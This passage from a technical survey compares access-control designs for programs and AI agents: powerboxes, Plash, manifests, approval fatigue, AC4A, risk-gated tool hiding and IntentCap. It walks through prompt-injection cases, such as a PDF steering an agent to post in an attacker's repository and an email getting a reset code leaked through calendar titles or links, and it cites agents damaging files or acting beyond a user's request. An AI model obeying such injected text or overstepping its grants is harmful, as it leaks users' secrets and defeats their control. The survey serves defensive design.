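Some of these entries are judgement calls. AgentCap gets "no" for G because its policy fixes the list of capabilities in advance, so creating a calendar entry does not create a capability for that entry. TACIT gets "mostly" for A because its code requests directories by path and then uses references inside them. It gets "partly" for F because it allows globally named capabilities, such as one for the console, and the object-capability rules forbid these. Odersky and colleagues argue that this is safe because a function that uses a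 global capability must declare it in its type. The compiler then enforces some of the restrictions that other systems enforce by limiting how references are passed.

Endo's references, Cloudflare's bindings, the objects in TACIT and the `Path` value of Zhou and colleagues are capabilities in the original sense, since each identifies a resource and carries the right to use it. The tokens in AgentCap are closer to keys, because the model names the tool and its arguments separately. Agent libOS stores rights with each process, as in the model of capabilities as rows, but the process still names the resource it wants. It also allows records that deny access, which a system of references would not need, because a program without a reference already has no access.

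CaMeL's labels, which are not capabilities in this sense, can prevent a leak that references alone do not. In the earlier GitLab example, the agent needs both the private project and the public issue, and a label on the project's contents can stop it from copying them into the comment.

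## Deciding which access to grant

A capability list, a namespace or a Landlock rule set can enforce Bob's decision about what `tidy` may use, but Bob has to make it. He could decide in advance because he knew which report he wanted to clean up. Access is harder to decide in advance for a spreadsheet program, which opens whichever file its user wants next, or for an AI agent, which may discover what it needs only halfway through a task.

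### The powerbox

A powerbox is a file dialog that gives a program access to the file its user chooses. Seaborn (2005), in *Call-return interface for file choosers?*, describes how one works. Suppose Bob uses the spreadsheet program Gnumeric and has given it no access to his documents:

1. Bob clicks "Open", and Gnumeric asks the powerbox, a separate process with access to all his files, to show a dialog.
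2. Bob chooses `budget.xls`.
3. The powerbox sends Gnumeric the file's name and gives it the right to use that file.

Bob would have chosen the file anyway, and the powerbox treats his choice as permission, so he has no extra question to answer. Seaborn thinks asking people whether a program may open a file only trains them to press "OK".

The powerbox protects Bob only if Gnumeric cannot make the choice for him, so the powerbox has to run outside Gnumeric and receive Bob's input directly. Seaborn rejected a design that put the powerbox inside the program's window, because the program would have passed key presses on to the powerbox and could have faked some.

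If a malicious spreadsheet takes over Gnumeric through a bug, it can damage `budget.xls` and ask for another powerbox. To get Bob's SSH keys, it would have to persuade him to find and choose them himself. Seaborn considers this very unlikely, though a convincing message asking for the keys might fool some people.

Powerboxes existed before 2005 in CapDesk, a desktop built on the language E, and Polaris, which restricts Windows programs. *Announce* (2005) introduced one for Gtk, a library that many Linux programs use for their windows. To the user, this powerbox looked like the ordinary dialog. Flatpak's *Working with the Sandbox* lists a file dialog among the *portals*, services that give a sandboxed application limited access to things outside the sandbox.

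### Plash

People also choose files when they type commands. In the earlier example, `cp foo.txt bar.txt` needed all of Bob's access because the shell passed it only names. Plash, a Unix shell from 2004, gives each command access to the files on its command line. Leonard, in *New toy*, tried these commands:

| Command | Access to Leonard's files |
|---|---|
| `cat text` | read `text` |
| `rm text` | read `text`, so `rm` cannot delete it |
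| `rm => text` | read and change `text`, so `rm` can delete it |
| `make 'all' + => .` | read and change everything in the current directory |

The arrow makes the files after it writable. The plus sign grants access to files without passing their names to the command, and the quotation marks show that `all` is not a file name. Bob would have to learn these marks, but otherwise he types the command as usual.

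Savannah's *Plash* explains how each command runs under an account with almost no permissions, in a chroot directory that doesn't contain the user's files. Plash replaces the C library's `open()` with a version that sends the file name to a server. If the name is in the command's private namespace, the server opens the file and sends back a file descriptor. This requires no changes to the kernel or to most existing programs.

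Leonard found a serious gap in the restrictions on graphical programs. These programs need a connection to the X server, which displays their windows, and a restricted file manager could use this connection to send an unrestricted one a command to delete everything.

### Files the user never names

The command `gcc -c foo.c` names one file, but the compiler also reads header files. Plash gives programs read access to system directories such as `/usr` by default, but Bob has to add the project's own headers. Seaborn's *Proposed plash-exec command* (2005) would let scripts use the same restrictions, but the person writing the script would have to work out the list of files in advance. Leonard gave `make` access to the whole project directory because it may use anything there.

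A powerbox has similar trouble with a spreadsheet that takes figures from other spreadsheets, or with a backup program that needs every file. It also does not restrict what a program does with a file once the user has chosen it. Unless something else blocks the network, Gnumeric can send `budget.xls` to anyone.

A *manifest* lists a program's needs before it runs. Android applications have one, and Flatpak applications have preset permissions as well as portals. *SHILL*, by Moore, Dimoulas and colleagues, attaches a similar declaration to each shell script. The declaration also limits the programs the script starts, and Bob could read it before deciding whether to run the script.

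Manifests work well for things a program always needs, such as its fonts and settings, but badly for documents. The developer cannot know which files Bob will open, so has to ask for all of them. Bob must then accept the whole list or do without the program.

### How people answer prompts

An approval prompt lets Bob wait to decide until the program requests access, when he should know more about the task. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this figure alone does not show that users are careless.

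Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a coding task without knowing what the study measured. In each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, although approving it did not run anything dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

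Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less to lose than people working on their own code. But that does not easily explain why the testers refused less often as sessions went on. The comparison also leaves out how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention *approval fatigue*. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with prompts turned off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file damage by agents and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do. For example, a prompt for `python3 setup.py` does not show the script's contents.

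A system could try to learn Bob's preferences from his earlier answers. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or a deadline rather than what people want.

Asking people to write rules in advance has not worked well either. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Some participants were asked to approve each action, some left the decisions to a model, and some set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

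The people who wrote rules blocked unwanted actions at a rate 20 percentage points lower than the people who approved each action, and 14.5 points lower than the model. They saw about 11 prompts on average instead of 18, but 114 of their 140 rules were set to "ask", so they had mostly postponed the decisions. People had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through.

Per-action approval did better in Yan's study than Anthropic's results might suggest. One likely reason is that Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts and should have refused more than a third of them, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones.

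### AC4A

Suppose Bob asks an agent to find a free day in June and book a flight. He has given only a goal, so the agent has to work out which calendar entries, flights and payment details it needs. A powerbox would have to interrupt him for each one.

Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, let users grant access to parts of a service. A permission combines a resource with an action, such as reading `Year(2026)::Month(June)` in a calendar. The calendar's developer supplies a function that works out which permissions a call needs. If Bob has granted read access for June and the agent asks for 25 June to 5 July, AC4A does the following:

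1. The function reports that the call needs to read June and July.
2. AC4A subtracts the permissions Bob has granted, which leaves July.
3. Because something remains, AC4A blocks the call and shows Bob what is missing.

In this example, the function rounds the dates to whole months, so Bob has to grant access to all of July when only five days are needed. A function that worked with individual days would avoid this.

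Sharma and Grossman say the subtraction is safe if it never returns anything outside the original need. That condition is too weak, because a function that always returned nothing would satisfy it and allow every call. The function must also keep every part of the need that Bob's permissions do not cover.

The same permissions work in a browser. A configuration file maps parts of a web page to resources, and AC4A hides the parts the agent may not use. Anything missing from the file stays visible, so a change to the website can expose private information until the file is updated.

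Sharma and Grossman tested AC4A in two case studies, a game of tic-tac-toe and a flight booking that involved Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. They made requests that AC4A should refuse. An agent with permission to read the June calendar could not read July or add an event on 29 June. It also could not book flight DL 1847 or read the credit card until the user allowed each action. They report no success rates and did not test whether ordinary users choose suitable permissions.

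The booking needed four grants, for the calendar, the flight search, the chosen flight and the card, so frequent use could bring back approval fatigue. Permissions also last until somebody removes them, so if Bob lets an agent change one appointment, the agent can later use the same permission to delete another appointment on that day.

AC4A can have a model draft permissions from Bob's request. In "Infer" mode, Bob must approve the draft. In "YOLO" mode, the system adds whatever permission a blocked call needs. Sharma and Grossman say this mode provides no security beyond a log.

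### Hiding tools until the agent needs them

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, use a planner to decide which tools the model can see at each step. Each tool has a list of the facts it needs and produces, and a risk level of 0, 1 or 4. Risky tools also need authorisation facts. The tool `send_email`, for example, needs `recipient_confirmed`. The planner looks for the sequence of tools that reaches the goal with the lowest score:

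score = number of steps + λ × total risk

The operator chooses λ. At the default value of 2, a high-risk tool adds as much to the score as eight extra steps. The planner shows the model only the next tools in the sequence and hides any risky tool that lacks the required authorisation. It then offers a tool that can establish the missing fact, such as one that asks the user to confirm the recipient. If no such tool exists, the planner stops and asks for help.

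The test used 100 simulated tools and 182 tasks. In 80 of the tasks, a risky tool looked useful before the agent had authorisation for it. Iyer and Babu wrote three injected instructions for each of these tasks, making 240 attacks. Their simulated agent always obeyed an injection if the tool was visible.

| Tools the agent could see | Risky tools visible per step | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
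| All | 26 | 100% |
| Ten best keyword matches | 2.66 | 100% |
| Tools it could run at that point | 1.51 | 75% |
| Next tools needed for the goal | 0.20 | 25% |
| Next tools needed, with risk gating (λ = 2) | 0.18 | 0% |

The agent completed every task in all five cases. Most of the reduction in visible risky tools came from showing only the tools the next step required, before any risk gating. With λ at 0.5, gating still stopped every attack, but completion fell to 89% because the planner chose risky shortcuts and then hid the tools those shortcuts required.

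Seven hosted language models gave the same results, 25% without gating and 0% with it. The 0% was almost inevitable because the models could not call a tool they did not have. The 25% corresponds to the 20 of 80 tasks in which Iyer and Babu had included a risky shortcut, so it can't be used to predict how often attacks would succeed elsewhere.

When Iyer and Babu let injected text create the authorisation facts, attacks succeeded 25% of the time, the same rate as without gating. A developer therefore has to make sure that a fact such as `recipient_confirmed` comes from the user or a reliable check, never from the text of an email.

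### IntentCap

Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, let a model draft grants but not approve them. Their system, IntentCap, calls a grant a *lease*. It specifies one operation, its arguments, how often the agent may use it and when it expires. Four sources fill different parts of the lease:

| Source | What it can supply |
|---|---|
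| User's request | goal, selected files, permitted destinations, approvals |
| Workflow instructions | steps of the procedure |
| Tool descriptions | available operations and the credentials they use |
| Results and files from the task | data |

Suppose Bob asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and create an issue in the repository `org/proj`. IntentCap handles the issue like this:

1. It records the selected files and the repository from structured parts of Bob's request.
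2. The model drafts a lease for one issue in `org/proj`, with text based on the PDFs, and indicates where the repository's name appears in Bob's request.
3. A checker with fixed rules confirms that each part comes from the right source and that the lease permits no more than Bob did.
4. The agent creates the issue, and the lease expires.

If a PDF contains a hidden instruction to use `attacker/repo`, the model may draft a lease for it. But the checker rejects the lease because that name does not appear in Bob's request.

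Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-related events from four agent benchmarks, and IntentCap accepted no unsafe ones. It also allowed all 3,813 harmless actions in a separate test. When they treated all four sources as equally trustworthy, the checker wrongly accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused. When they merged only two sources, it still accepted 43% to 50%. This is good evidence that the checker needs to keep the sources separate.

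Replaying recorded events does not show how the system would perform against an attacker who adapts to it. Zheng and colleagues have not yet tested adaptive attacks on the drafting or on the labels that identify each source. They also have not measured how much the checks slow an agent.

### If the drafting model is misled

In AC4A's "YOLO" mode, a misled model can give the agent any access the agent requests. In "Infer" mode, Bob has to notice the mistake, and Anthropic's experiment suggests that he may miss it after approving fifty harmless drafts. IntentCap's checker blocks anything beyond Bob's request, even if an attacker fully controls the model.

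The model can still misuse the access Bob permitted. If his request names a private repository to read and a public one to post in, the model could swap them unless the recorded request specifies what each is for. It can also put confidential figures from a PDF into an issue, because the issue's text is allowed to come from that PDF. Or it can draft leases too narrow for the task to succeed.

A mistake in labelling is more dangerous, because the checker relies on the labels. If Bob pastes a stranger's message into his request and IntentCap treats it as his own words, a repository named in that message would count as Bob's choice. The prototype avoids this by not letting pasted documents supply destinations or approvals, but it must also refuse when Bob wants the agent to reply to an address in the pasted text.

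### Permission to read mail and to send it

Suppose Bob asks his agent to read this week's mail and send Alice a summary. The agent needs to read his mail and to send a message, so both grants are justified. One email contains a code for resetting Bob's bank password. In another, a stranger tells the agent to reveal the code.

| Design | Can the agent send the code to Mallory? | Can it put the code in Alice's summary? |
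|---|---|---|
| AC4A | no, if the mail service treats recipients as resources and Bob grants only Alice | yes |
| Risk-aware gating | yes, once it has authorisation to send | yes |
| IntentCap | no, because Bob's request does not name Mallory | yes, because the summary may contain text from his mail |

Restricting the recipient prevents the worse outcome. Risk-aware gating does not restrict the recipient, because it controls which tools the agent can see, not the arguments of an authorised call. In Iyer and Babu's example, reading the email confirms the recipient, so `send_email` becomes available just after the agent has read the attacker's text. They acknowledge that risk levels for individual tools do not capture dangers that arise from a sequence of calls.

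A limit on combinations could forbid the agent from sending anything after reading private mail. This would stop both disclosures, but it would also stop Bob's summary. A looser rule could depend on the destination. For example, Claude Code's auto mode checks whether a `git push` goes to a public or private repository, because the same command can be routine or a leak.

Such a rule has to cover every way the agent can send data out. Without `send_email`, the agent might put the code in the title of a calendar event and invite Mallory, or open a link with the code in its address. A set of 100 tools contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, too many to review individually. One rule can cover them all if somebody first sorts the tools into those that read private data and those that can send data out.

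The sorting is difficult to automate, and overlooking one way to send data would be enough to defeat the rule. Yan tested a model that classified tools from their names, descriptions and inputs. On 100 deliberately difficult tools, it agreed with people about the main action 90% of the time, but about the complete set of actions only 69% of the time.

The system also has to remember what the agent has already done. Zheng and colleagues wrote seven multi-step workflows and divided the record of earlier steps among independent checks, which wrongly accepted five of the seven. The sample is tiny, but it shows how checks can miss a problem when none has the whole record.

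Bob could use one agent to read his mail and another to send messages, but this helps only if little information passes between them. If the first agent can pass on only a choice among eight meeting times, each message carries at most three bits, much less than a password code. A written summary could contain the whole code. Information-flow labels could allow the summary but block it from going to anyone who isn't allowed to read its sources. They would not keep the code from Alice if she is allowed to read all of Bob's mail.

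Whether Alice should see a particular sentence may depend on things only Bob knows, so the agent could show him the finished message before sending it. This is still an approval prompt, but Bob would see one per message instead of one per command, and he could read exactly what Alice would receive. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of permission requests, so people may pay more attention to larger decisions. However, many of the plan rejections were probably about quality, not safety.
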